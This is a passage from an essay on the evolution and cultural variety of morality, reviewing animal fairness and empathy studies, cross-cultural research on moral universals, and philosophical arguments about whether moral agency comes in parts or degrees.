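This is strong evidence against the usual reading of the 2003 experiment, but it does not prove that animals have no sense of fairness. The last comparison is uncertain enough to allow for a modest effect, and combining species could hide an effect in one of them. Ritov and colleagues also left out experiments on dogs, many of which reported inequity aversion, because these counted how many times a dog obeyed a command instead of recording a yes or no. But humans do respond to the comparison itself in equivalent experiments, and in every culture studied so far, children as young as four will give up a reward to avoid getting less than someone else.

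Chimpanzees that refuse a poorer food may be disappointed by how a human treated them rather than by what another chimpanzee got. Jan Engelmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees the poorer of two foods, sometimes through a human and sometimes through a machine, with or without a partner who got the better food. The chimpanzees refused more often when a human handed out the food, whether or not a partner was there.

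Radovanović and colleagues repeated this test with six bonobos and got a different result. The bonobos refused most often when a machine gave the better food to a partner, as expected if they disliked the inequity, though only three of them took part in the machine version. They did not refuse more when a human did the same thing, and the researchers have no plausible explanation for this. In a separate token experiment, which pooled new and older data from nine bonobos, the odds of completing an exchange were about three times as high when both animals got the same food. Bonobos are therefore the best current candidates for inequity aversion among the apes, but the evidence comes from very few animals.

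Even a firm result would show only part of what people mean by fairness. *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a review, notes that an animal that refuses its reward makes the inequity worse, because its partner keeps the better food. In the game researchers usually use to test humans, refusing an unfair split leaves both players with nothing. A capuchin that throws away its cucumber may resent its own treatment without preferring equal shares. Someone with a full sense of fairness would sometimes also object to getting *more* than a partner.

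### Punishing wrongs done to others

It is also easier to find chimpanzees resenting how they are treated themselves than responding to how others are treated. *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees* (Riedl, Jensen and colleagues, 2012) tested whether chimpanzees would punish a thief for stealing from another chimpanzee. According to National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they’ve been personally wronged*, 13 chimpanzees took turns in three roles. One worked to get food out of a box, a second could pull the food away, and a third could then open a trapdoor that sent the stolen food out of everyone's reach.

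The psychologist Robert Kurzban (2012) reports in *Immoralistic Chimps* that dominant chimpanzees opened the trapdoor about 40 percent of the time when the thief had taken their own food. When the food belonged to another chimpanzee, the rate was about 20 percent, about the same as when there had been no theft. It made no difference whether the victim was a close relative.

De Waal objected that chimpanzees in the wild can rarely take away another's food without getting it themselves, so the task may have meant little to them. This is a reasonable worry, but the same chimpanzees did use the trapdoor against those who robbed them, so they probably understood what it did. As Kurzban notes, revenge is simple to explain because it teaches others not to harm the animal again, but it is much less clear what an animal gains by avenging another.

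Chimpanzee revenge is still fairly selective. Jensen, Call and Tomasello found in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* that chimpanzees knocked food away from a partner who had stolen it from them, but not when they had simply ended up worse off. Together with Engelmann's results, this suggests that chimpanzees care about what a particular individual has done to them. They treat favours similarly. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* reports that chimpanzees repaid a partner who had apparently taken a risk for them, but did not reward one they had seen helping others.

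High-ranking chimpanzees do sometimes break up fights without taking sides. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* interprets this as concern for the community. But a chimpanzee might also stop a fight to assert its rank or protect females. Keith Jensen, one of Riedl's co-authors, suggested to National Geographic that it might do so because it finds fighting annoying.

The clearest case of third-party punishment outside humans is in cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger "client" fish but prefer the clients' mucus. If a female takes a bite of mucus while working with a male, the male chases her. He isn't quite a disinterested third party, though, because the bitten client may leave, and he then loses his meal.

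### Whether animals have norms

Punishment is only one way to maintain a norm. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, use much the same broad definition of a norm as Andrews did in her review of *A Better Ape*. They propose that researchers look for behaviour that fits this definition before asking what goes on in the animals' minds. The definition even covers swarming Mormon crickets, which eat any cricket that stops marching.

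Andrews and colleagues describe each norm on six dimensions to distinguish crickets from people. Four concern the individual: how it represents the rule, how it understands others' behaviour, whether it acts as part of a group, and what motivates it. The other two are punishment and teaching. A cricket marches to eat and avoid being eaten and need not represent any rule, whereas a person can state the rule, discuss it and follow it in private. Other animals could fall in between, and could score high on one dimension and low on another.

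Andrews and colleagues call the evidence for animal norms only suggestive. Researchers taught groups of vervet monkeys to prefer either pink or blue corn, and monkeys that moved to a group with the opposite preference switched colours, though both were available. This looks like conformity to a local custom, but newcomers might copy residents simply because residents usually know what is safe to eat. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* that the switch would count as normative behaviour if newcomers made it because residents rewarded the local choice or punished the other. For most supposed animal norms, nobody has recorded what happens to animals that deviate.

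Such a record exists for vervets in a different situation. Females groom males who join in fights against neighbouring groups and attack males who don't. This fits Heyes's description of enforcement quite well, if it leads more males to fight. The simpler explanation is that each female rewards what benefits her and each male learns which behaviour is rewarded. *The emergence of human prosociality*, a sceptical review, makes the same point about primates in general. It argues that individual learning and fear of retaliation are enough to explain why a subordinate leaves a dominant's food alone, whether or not the animal regards the rule as binding on everyone.

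Andrews and colleagues could reply that much human conformity is no more sophisticated. Commuters, for example, walk up a crowded escalator because people bump into them if they stand still. The reply is correct, and it is a good reason not to require more of animals than of people. But it also means that finding a norm in Andrews and colleagues' broad sense would not show that an animal has *moral* norms, or that it has internalised any norms.

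### De Waal and Korsgaard on where morality begins

De Waal thought that human morality developed from emotions that other animals share. In *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), he attacked "veneer theory", the idea that morality is a thin cultural coating over a selfish nature. Sympathy and the exchange of favours in apes suggested to him that morality's foundations are much older than humanity. According to National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, he interpreted the rat experiment similarly, suggesting that ancient brain circuits give mammals an emotional stake in one another's situation and that these circuits originated in mothers' care for their young.

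Korsgaard, replying to de Waal in the same book, also rejects veneer theory and accepts that animals act intelligently for purposes of their own. But she does not think a kind purpose makes an act moral. An animal does what its fear or affection makes seem called for, whereas a human being can notice the feeling and ask whether it is a good reason to act. Korsgaard holds that morality begins with this ability, which she calls normative self-government.

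Suppose a woman finds her brother in tears and feels an urge to comfort him. A vole with a similar urge would just start grooming, but she can first ask whether she should comfort him, since he may be crying because their mother caught him stealing. If she decides to comfort him anyway, she has treated his distress as a good enough reason.

De Waal conceded much of this. He divided morality into three levels: emotions such as sympathy, social pressure to behave well, and reasoned judgement about what anyone ought to do. He found the first in other primates, the second to a limited extent, and hardly any sign of the third. The two therefore largely agree about what apes can do, but disagree about whether reflection adds a level to an existing morality or creates morality.

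This is only partly a dispute about the word "morality". Korsgaard's view implies that the ability to reflect on motives changes them, because a creature that can reject an urge is responsible for acting on it. Human toddlers start to comfort others in their second year, presumably well before they can examine their own motives, which supports de Waal's view of where concern comes from. It does not show that an adult's concern still works the same way, and no experiment on voles could either.

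### Acting from moral emotion without responsibility

The philosophers Mark Rowlands and Susana Monsó take a position between these two. In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), Rowlands calls a creature a moral *subject* if moral considerations can motivate it, even if it is not responsible for what it does. On this view, a dog that comforts an injured companion because the companion's suffering upsets it acts for a moral reason, but nobody should blame another dog for failing to do the same. Such an animal would meet only one of the two conditions for moral agency.

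Korsgaard would object that the dog is merely subject to its feelings, because it cannot step back and assess them. Rowlands replies that stepping back does not by itself give anyone control. If the woman's urge to comfort her brother just happens to her, then her later thought that the urge is a good reason may just happen to her too, and a further thought about that thought would not help. This is a serious problem for the claim that reflection frees people from their impulses, but less of one for the more modest claim that reflection lets them respond to reasons a dog cannot consider, such as the fact that the brother stole the money.

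Monsó argues that an animal can have a moral response to a companion's distress without understanding that the companion has a mind. Signs of distress in others could reliably upset the animal and move it to help even if it had no idea what distress is. But its feeling must be *about* the other animal. A crow that becomes agitated because its neighbours are agitated has only caught their mood. The voles arguably do more than that, since they direct their grooming at the partner who received the shocks.

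Simoneau-Gilbert goes further and argues that catching another's suffering gives an animal access to the fact that suffering is bad. She also thinks that animals' anger can express expectations about how others should treat them, and that people may be justified in holding some domesticated animals responsible. The chimpanzees' revenge on thieves fits her claim about anger. Her claim about suffering is harder to establish, because an animal that finds another's distress unpleasant might be responding to something bad without registering it *as* bad, just as it might avoid a foul smell. The voles' indifference to strangers also suggests that they are not moved by suffering as such, though people are partial to their friends too.

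### Which capacities come apart

The best-supported conclusion is that concern for others can exist without moral reasoning. The vole responds selectively to a partner's distress, however much of its motive is to relieve its own, and it does so without language or any sign that it can assess its motives. Chimpanzees also retaliate for wrongs done to themselves without punishing wrongs done to others, provided that the trapdoor experiment was a fair test.

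Concern and enforcement may be separable too. Prairie voles console one another, and nobody has reported that they police one another. Male cleaner fish punish, with no known sign of sympathy, though they may only be protecting their meals. But few researchers have looked for policing in voles or sympathy in cleaner fish. The case would be stronger if one research group tested both capacities in both species.

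Researchers have not yet firmly established a sense of fairness in any other animal. Fairness could be a separate capacity that only humans have, or depend on norms, language or the ability to act as a "we". The evidence fits Tomasello's theory, in which sympathy evolved early and fairness and obligation emerged together later, at least as well as it fits Kumar and Campbell's longer list of separate emotions. Comparisons between species also cannot yet separate internalised norms from moral reasoning, since humans are the only clear example of either. Humans also feel concern, so no known species can show whether a creature without concern could reason morally.

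## What moral rules share and how they differ across societies

Only humans are known to have a large body of moral rules, so finding out whether those rules have a common source requires comparing human societies. The rules can look very different, especially those about marriage and food, but people in distant places praise loyalty to relatives and condemn theft. Oxford researcher Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation traces these similarities to problems that people face wherever they live together.

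### Seven ways to cooperate

Earlier theories of this type concentrated on helping relatives and exchanging favours. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, use game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do, to extend the list. Unlike a zero-sum game such as poker, in which one player wins only what another loses, a non-zero-sum game allows both players to gain, or at least to avoid a loss. There are several types of non-zero-sum game with different solutions, and on this theory morality is the collection of solutions that evolution and culture have produced.

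Family duty comes from relatives sharing genes. In the standard model, a gene for helping relatives spreads if rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is what the relative gains and c is what the helper loses. For full sisters r is one half, so the gene spreads only if the sister gains more than twice what the helper loses. Group loyalty solves problems of coordination. Drivers are safer if they all keep to the same side of the road, and it hardly matters which, so each does well to follow the local custom. Reciprocity deals with cheats. A farmer who accepts help with his harvest and stays at home during his neighbour's gains by it, unless people stop helping those who don't repay.

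The other four solutions settle disputes without a damaging fight. If two men want the same field, they can display their strength and courage, and the weaker can give way. Curry and colleagues think this is why people admire both bravery and deference to superiors. The men could also divide the field or leave it to whoever had it first, which on this theory are the origins of fairness and property rights. The theory predicts that people in every society will regard all seven kinds of behaviour as morally good.

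To test this, Curry and colleagues used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' detailed descriptions of societies. They took an existing sample of 60 societies from six regions, designed to be representative, and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of the researchers read every paragraph. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, separately coded the 1,426 that seemed relevant, and the three then discussed their disagreements. This produced 962 observations of a society judging one of the seven behaviours good or bad, and 961 of the judgements were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired people who stole openly because it showed that they were not afraid of anyone.

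Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies, including the original 60. They listed words for each value, such as "give-and-take" for reciprocity and "gallant" for heroism, and counted them by computer in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The frequencies differed only slightly between regions, and between hunters, herders and farmers. The table shows the percentage of societies in which each method detected each value.

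| Value | Human coders, 60 societies | Program, same 60 | Program, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (for the program, also generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

Counting words is a crude substitute for reading. The list for family values includes "paternoster", a name for the Lord's Prayer. The program found 110 of the 138 paragraphs that human coders had marked as about family duty, but it also picked out 469 others. Alfano and colleagues accept that it overestimates, but argue that it probably does so to about the same extent in the new societies as in the original 60. If so, the new societies resemble the original ones. That is useful support for the earlier study, but the program's figures are poor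 evidence of how common each value is.

### What favourable mentions leave out

A favourable mention shows that people valued something, but not how much. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before the wider group and others did the reverse, but their method could not measure this. In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong points out that views can differ even within one tradition. Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow righteousness when it conflicts with his father's wishes. A coder could record that both men valued family loyalty, although they would have given the son opposite advice. Respect for property likewise counts as one value, though societies disagreed about who could own what, and some allowed slavery.

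Coders also found more of the seven values in societies that anthropologists had written more about, so some values that seem absent probably just went unrecorded. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion in 15 cultures, warns that databases of this kind have missing data and unrepresentative samples. Fairness may look rare mainly because Curry and colleagues counted only the division of a disputed resource. They left out general praise for sharing, which was common, because they often could not tell whether it meant sharing with relatives, friends or everyone.

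The psychologist Paul Bloom, in another comment, objects that the study looked only for cooperative values. To show that morality consists of cooperation, one must also show that people don't moralise anything else, and Bloom thinks they plainly do. For example, people care how others treat the dead, and their outrage at a man who has sex with a pig is unlikely to be about how well he cooperates. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a 2021 review, also criticises the theory for neglecting disgust.

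Curry and colleagues reply that much of sexual morality may be about cooperation over sex. Adultery breaks an agreement, and incest harms close relatives through inbreeding. Careless disposal of corpses can spread disease. These explanations are plausible. But Curry and colleagues also say that people condemn bestiality because it suggests a man cannot attract a partner. That might explain why people would laugh at him, but not why they would think he had done something wrong.

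The theory can also accommodate exceptions. Curry and colleagues hold that people condemn a cooperative act only when it interferes with some greater cooperation or when another of the seven values outweighs it. The Chuuk admired open theft as a display of dominance, which on this account is a case of boldness outweighing property. That reading is fair, because seven other passages show that the Chuuk did respect property. This kind of explanation works less well for the !Kung San of southern Africa, one of the apparent counterexamples that Alfano and colleagues found. According to the ethnographer, the !Kung attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive manhood, and their heroes are healers. Since the passage describes people who don't admire warriors, it doesn't show another value outweighing that admiration.

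### Autonomy, community and divinity

Richard Shweder's research in India emphasizes moral concerns that are hard to explain by cooperation. In his comparison of views on 39 practices in Bhubaneswar and Chicago, many of the Indian participants thought it wrong for a widow to eat fish regularly. They explained that fish is a "hot" food that arouses sexual desire, and that a widow who gave in to desire would offend her husband's spirit.

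In 1997 Shweder and three colleagues returned to the Indian interviews and sorted the reasons people had given into three groups. In the ethics of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences and rights, and the main wrongs are harm, injustice and interference with freedom. In the ethics of community, a person holds a position in a family or other group, and does wrong by neglecting the duties of that position. In the ethics of divinity, a person has a soul or some other sacred element, and impure acts degrade it. Shweder thought all three occur in many societies but that each society develops some of them further than others. Educated Americans, for example, talk mostly about autonomy. Haidt later built moral foundations theory partly on this work.

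An American might say that what the widow eats is her own business, while her neighbours in Bhubaneswar appeal to her duty as a wife and the state of her soul. Curry could reply that the rule protects marriage, which is a form of cooperation. Both accounts could be right, because Shweder describes the reasons people give and Curry describes what the rules accomplish. Shweder's groups are limited, however, because they come from the reasons people gave about practices the researchers chose, and because one person can use all three kinds of reason in a single conversation.

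### How far intentions excuse

People who agree that an act is wrong may still disagree about how much to blame the person who did it. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Two were Western (Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine), and the other eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers. In the stories, a man struck another person, took a bag, poisoned a well or ate a forbidden food. In some versions he acted on purpose or had a motive for the act. In others he acted by accident, for example by mistaking the bag for his own, or had a motive not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much he should be punished and how it would affect his reputation.

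Across the ten societies, an intention or motive raised the odds of a harsher rating about fivefold. The odds rose by a factor of 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only about 1.5 for eating the forbidden food. Intentions mattered most in the two Western societies and made no significant difference overall on the Fijian island of Yasawa or among the Himba of Namibia. People in those last two societies, and among the Hadza of Tanzania, judged someone who poisoned a well by mistake about as harshly as someone who did it on purpose.

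Other stories varied a man's reasons for hitting someone. Almost everywhere, including on Yasawa, participants largely excused him if he was defending himself or had to hit the person to reach a bucket and put out a fire. That fits Curry's view that people condemn harm only when it is uncooperative, and counts against Bloom's suggestion that hitting someone is a basic wrong in itself. Participants in Los Angeles were also lenient if the man was insane or wrongly thought he was breaking up a fight, but those on Yasawa were not. A sincere belief in hitting weak people to toughen them up did not help him in any society.

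Barrett and colleagues conclude that people in every society take reasons into account in some judgements, but not in the same judgements or to the same degree. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue against the further claim that some cultures simply pay less attention to other people's minds. In a survey of ethnographies they discuss, 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information had some form of strict liability, usually for killing, with the same penalty whether or not the killer meant it. But these societies generally distinguish accidents from deliberate harm in other matters. Western law has strict liability too, as when a driver must pay a speeding fine even if he misread the speedometer.

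Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe on the whole community, even if the couple did not know they were related. Yet the same adults distinguish between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident, which calls for an apology and compensation, and killing it on purpose, which would bring the offender before a village assembly. They understand intentions, but they think incest does damage that innocent intentions cannot prevent, just as a poisoned well is deadly even if someone poisoned it by accident.

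Barrett and Saxe may slightly overstate their case. They point out that the 2016 results varied most in how severely each society judged each type of wrong, but that variation doesn't measure how much intentions mattered. The weight people gave to intentions varied about as much between societies as between types of wrong, so the differences between societies are real. There is better evidence that everyone has the underlying ability. In a separate experiment, prompting people to think about a character's thoughts changed the judgements of indigenous Fijians on Yasawa more than those of North Americans, so the Fijians could evidently take thoughts into account even if they didn't usually do so.

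### Dividing money with strangers

Researchers can also watch what people do instead of asking what they think. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. If both cared only about money, the first would offer the smallest possible amount and the second would accept it, since a little is better than nothing. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran this game, and two others on sharing and cooperation, in 15 small-scale societies. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) reports that people did not behave as this selfish model predicts in any of the societies.

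They also behaved differently from one another. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates a debt to the giver. In general, people cooperated more in the games if their society traded more in markets and if its way of life offered larger gains from cooperation.

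Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, compared how people in 15 populations played economic games. People made fairer offers in populations that bought a larger share of their calories, which was the study's measure of involvement in markets, and they were more willing to punish unfairness in larger communities. The researchers suggest that large societies could grow only once people had norms for dealing with strangers. With so few populations, it is hard to tell whether taking part in markets makes people fairer or fair dealing makes markets possible. A low offer also doesn't show that a person has no sense of fairness, because an anonymous exchange of cash with a stranger is familiar to shoppers but very odd to people who share food only with those they know.

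People who agree that fairness matters can still disagree about what it requires, often in ways that favor themselves. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more thought it fairer to divide the earnings by effort, and the other thought it fairer to divide them equally.

### Machery's historical thesis

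All of this research assumes that one can recognise a moral rule in any society, which the philosopher Edouard Machery doubts. He accepts that every society has norms, but thinks that sorting them into moral and non-moral ones is a historical invention found only in some cultures. If he is right, a society can have norms without this distinction, just as it can have days without grouping them into seven-day weeks.

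Machery draws part of his evidence from language. Most languages have words for good and bad and for what one must do, but many have no obvious equivalent of "moral". He also points to the trouble researchers have had with Turiel's test for telling moral wrongs from breaches of convention. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found that people tended to condemn an act less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of it. Philosophers have not found a better criterion, although dozens of them spent decades trying to define morality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. Their failure is what one would expect if the category were a local accident, but other concepts, such as "game", have also resisted definition.

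The study of 60 societies doesn't address Machery's claim, though it may seem to refute it. Its coders counted any behaviour that a source described as good, right or a duty, and they counted correct etiquette and forms of address as respect for superiors. A society that made no distinction between manners and morals would easily have counted as having the moral rules the study looked for. In 2010 Machery and Ron Mallon complained that nobody had shown that norms in many cultures fit a "rich characterization of moral norms", and this still largely hasn't been shown.

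The argument from language is weaker. English speakers understand the relationship between a bride's parents and the groom's, even though English has no everyday word for it. Some languages may also have a closer equivalent of "moral" than Machery expects. Alfano and colleagues quote an ethnographer of the Orokaiva of Papua New Guinea who translated the word *igege* as "moral law" or "moral prohibition", and whose examples are rules against stealing vegetables, canoes or spears and against usurping another man's fishing rights. Machery could fairly answer that "moral" is the ethnographer's word, and that we would need to know whether *igege* also covers table manners.

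Fessler and colleagues' results do less to undermine the idea that every society has a category of moral wrongs than they seem to, since someone can condemn a distant theft less severely and still think it wrong. No society excused the man who believed in hitting weak people, which Barrett and colleagues take as a sign that people nearly everywhere treat some wrongs as more than a matter of opinion. The evidence would be better if participants had also judged someone who sincerely rejected a rule of etiquette. Machery has shown that psychologists assumed the category was universal, but not that any society lacks it. Even if he is right that some do, people in those societies could still feel guilt, blame one another and teach their children rules.

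### What ethnographers add

An anthropologist who lives with people for a year or more can learn things that a visitor who reads them a story will not. Alfano and colleagues quote two ethnographers of the Navajo who seem to contradict each other. One writes that a Navajo must repay every debt and favour, but adds that strict repayment is the rule mainly between people who are not close relatives. The other writes that help is free, and remembers a man saying, "Thanks, you can do it again some day." This ethnographer thinks that people help to create general goodwill, and that help in return counts as a new kindness rather than repayment. A coder who could record only whether the Navajo value reciprocity would miss most of this.

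The anthropologist Webb Keane puts dealings between people at the centre of ethics. In *Ethical Life* (2016), Keane borrows the idea of an "affordance" from psychology. A chair affords sitting, but one can also stand on it to change a light bulb. Similarly, abilities that all humans share, such as seeing things from another person's point of view, make an ethical life possible without determining what form it takes. The Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea, whom Barrett and Saxe discuss, hold that nobody can know another person's mind. In legal disputes they almost never say what someone was thinking, and they insist that only God knows a person's reasons. People in Los Angeles, by contrast, routinely speculate about one another's motives. The two groups may well have the same ability but different rules about using it in public.

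*Animals, Robots, Gods* (Keane, 2025) extends this approach to relations with non-humans. Its main argument, as Kober (2026) summarises it, is that robots and AI raise the latest version of questions people have always faced about animals, spirits and gods. Some hunters, for example, treat their prey as if it were a person with whom they have an ethical relationship. Keane suggests that the line between robots and living things is less sharp in Japan because objects can have spirits in Shinto. Taiwanese fans of pop culture have adapted customs for honouring carved gods to dolls and robots. People may fit AI into such traditions in different ways, as a servant in one place and as something like an oracle in another.

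Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, admire the range of Keane's examples but find many of them thinly supported. For instance, Keane relies on one American nurse's view of babies on life support as unnatural hybrids, and later writes as if the view were common. They also object that a culture's way of treating a cow or a machine may suit its people and still be wrong, if the cow or machine can suffer. This seems right, and a similar point applies to agency. We can learn a good deal about people's customs from whether they thank or blame a robot, but very little about what the robot can do.

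### Varied rules and separate capacities

Cooperation is probably the main function of moral rules, but not the only one. Alfano and colleagues compare moral rules to eating utensils, which differ from place to place but do the same job. The comparison fits rules about property and fairness well, since every society needs some way to settle who gets what, and several ways will work. It fits rules about sex, food and the dead less well. Wong suggests that morality also gives people ideals of a worthwhile life and helps them put their own desires in order.

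One could also conclude that morality consists of several independent concerns. These could still serve a single function, and Curry holds both views. If the concerns are independent, people must be able to value one highly and another very little, and the differences in how societies rank family, group and honour suggest that they can. The number of concerns is much less certain. Shweder counts three and Curry seven, and each count depends partly on what the researchers asked about or looked for. Machery's conclusion that there is no universal category of the moral is compatible with both a single function and several concerns. People everywhere might care about kin, property and purity, and benefit from doing so, without ever classing some of their rules as moral.

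None of these conclusions shows how many psychological capacities morality requires. Children in Lima learn Spanish and children in Osaka learn Japanese, but nobody infers that they have different abilities to learn a language. A single ability to pick up local norms could produce the Navajo rules in one child and the Ku Waru rules in another. Some psychologists and philosophers think morality comes from one such general ability. Curry and colleagues disagree and expect each kind of cooperation to have its own evolved mechanisms, but their survey of 60 societies would have had the same results under either view.

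A shared rule also does not show that people have the same reasons for following it. If every society had the same rule against theft, some people might keep it out of sympathy for the owner, some from habit, and some because they had thought about what would happen if everyone stole. Societies can also have different rules solely because they hold different beliefs, as Turiel and colleagues argued about the son's haircut in Bhubaneswar.

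Evidence for separate capacities has to come from individuals. It would help to know whether people who are unusually poor at one part of morality, such as feeling sympathy, are still good at another, such as learning rules. It would also help to know whether the parts develop at different ages or have different genetic influences. Alfano and colleagues cite earlier research that supports genetically distinct mechanisms for the different kinds of cooperation. This is the right kind of evidence, and we would learn more about capacities from a few good studies of this kind than from adding another 200 societies to the archive.

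## How the plurality of morality bears on who counts as a moral agent

Suppose further research confirms that concern for others, the learning of norms and moral reasoning are separate capacities. It is tempting to conclude that moral agency must be plural too, so that a chimpanzee has a little of it and a company has a little of a different sort. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Human morality rests on several distinct capacities.
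2. An entity can have some of these capacities without the others, and can have each to a greater or lesser degree.
3. So an entity can have part of what moral agency requires, or have it to some degree.
4. So moral agency is plural or comes in degrees.

Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2, which describe how humans come to think and act morally. It needs the further premise that moral agency requires, in anyone, whatever produces morality in humans. That premise is not obvious, because the same ability can have different sources. People find their way home by remembering landmarks, reading signs and asking for directions, while pigeons use the sun and the earth's magnetic field, and being unable to read signs does not make a pigeon only a partial navigator.

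*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023), a thesis on whether machines could be moral agents, describes the evolved capacities that let humans respond to moral reasons. It treats these capacities as sufficient for doing so but avoids the mistake of treating them as necessary, and allows that other beings might respond to moral reasons differently.

The missing premise also explains why de Waal and Korsgaard seemed to disagree more than they did. De Waal compared Korsgaard to someone who climbs a tower and then declares everything below the top irrelevant. Simoneau-Gilbert reports that the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick, in reply, points out that Korsgaard can accept de Waal's whole account of how morality evolved. She is asking which abilities something must have to count as a moral agent, and the history of those abilities in our species does not answer that question.

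Someone could still defend the premise for one capacity at a time, by arguing that empathy, for example, is part of being a fit target for blame. But even if that defence succeeded, step 4 would not follow from step 3 without a rule for how the capacities combine to make an agent. Driving, similarly, requires eyesight, quick reactions and knowledge of road signs, which are separate abilities that come in degrees, yet a person either has a driving licence or does not.

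### Five rules for combining capacities

The scores in this table are invented and are not estimates of what any real firm or language model can do. Nobody has measured these capacities on a common scale. A score of 5 counts as a pass.

| Invented scores out of 10 | Concern | Norms | Reasoning | All required | Any one suffices | Total of 15 or more | Agent in which domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
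| Typical adult | 8 | 8 | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes (23) | Suffering, agreements |
| Person with psychopathy | 1 | 6 | 6 | No | Yes | No (13) | Agreements |
| Chimpanzee | 5 | 2 | 1 | No | Yes | No (8) | Suffering |
| Firm | 2 | 7 | 6 | No | Yes | Yes (15) | Agreements |
| Language model | 1 | 7 | 8 | No | Yes | Yes (16) | Agreements |

If all three capacities are required, only the adult is a moral agent. Philosophers often exclude machines with a rule like this. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) reports that people usually rule out robots because they lack features such as consciousness, intentionality or empathy. The philosopher Christian List similarly requires a firm to meet every one of his conditions before it can be held responsible. But this kind of rule is harsh on unusual humans. It would exclude a woman who feels little for other people but scrupulously keeps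 her word and pays her debts because she thinks she should.

If any one capacity suffices, all five entities qualify as moral agents. This standard is too broad if a moral agent must be responsible for what it does, because an animal might feel concern for its partner without being able to consider any reason for acting differently.

Adding up the scores lets strength in one capacity make up for weakness in another. With equal weights, the firm and the language model qualify as moral agents along with the adult. But if concern counts double and the pass mark rises to 20 out of 40, they score 17 each and no longer qualify. The result therefore depends on the weights, and it is hard to see what would justify one set over another. The capacities also probably can't compensate for each other in this way, just as excellent eyesight can't make up for a driver not knowing what a red light means.

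In the domain column, whether a candidate counts as a moral agent depends on the kind of moral matter. A candidate must pass on concern to be an agent in matters of others' suffering, and on both norms and reasoning to be an agent in matters of agreements. The chimpanzee therefore qualifies only in the first domain, and the person with psychopathy, the firm and the language model qualify only in the second.

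The remaining rule is to report the three scores as a capacity profile and give no verdict. The profile contains more information than any of the verdicts, but it doesn't determine whether to blame the firm.

The adult qualifies as a moral agent under every rule that gives a verdict. For the other four, the verdict depends on the rule, even though their scores stay the same. Someone can therefore accept all the evidence that morality has several parts and still choose the strictest rule or the most lenient.

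Pluralism about principles does not settle the choice either. Ross lists several distinct duties, such as keeping promises and showing gratitude, but holds that an agent must weigh them against each other. An agent that understood promises but could not see why anyone's injury mattered would keep an appointment for coffee instead of helping a cyclist bleeding in the road. It would be unreliable even about promises, because it could not tell when to break one. A pluralist about principles therefore has some reason to prefer the rule that requires everything, even though Ross's list might seem to favour the domain rule, with a separate kind of agency for each duty.

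### Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility

We can also divide agency by the response it makes appropriate. The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two "faces" of responsibility. As Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an act is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is and what she values, and she is accountable for it if it is fair to impose sanctions on her because of it.

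David Shoemaker added a third kind of responsibility. In his article *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, he argued that theories like Scanlon's conflate two of the three kinds and ignore the other. He was interested in people about whom most of us feel ambivalent, such as those with dementia, psychopathy or a mild intellectual disability. In *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins*, a summary of his book, Shoemaker (2018) explains that we feel this way because such people are responsible in some ways and not in others.

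Suppose a man laughs at a colleague who has just lost her father. Others may disdain him as callous, which is a judgement of his character. Shoemaker calls this *attributability*, and it requires a "deep self" made up of the man's cares and commitments. Others may also ask why he laughed instead of keeping quiet. This is *answerability*, which concerns the quality of his judgement and makes sense only if he could see some reason for keeping quiet. It goes with regret and pride. The colleague may be angry, which Shoemaker links to *accountability*. On his view, her anger is a demand that the man acknowledge what he did to her, so it is appropriate only if the man is capable of empathy.

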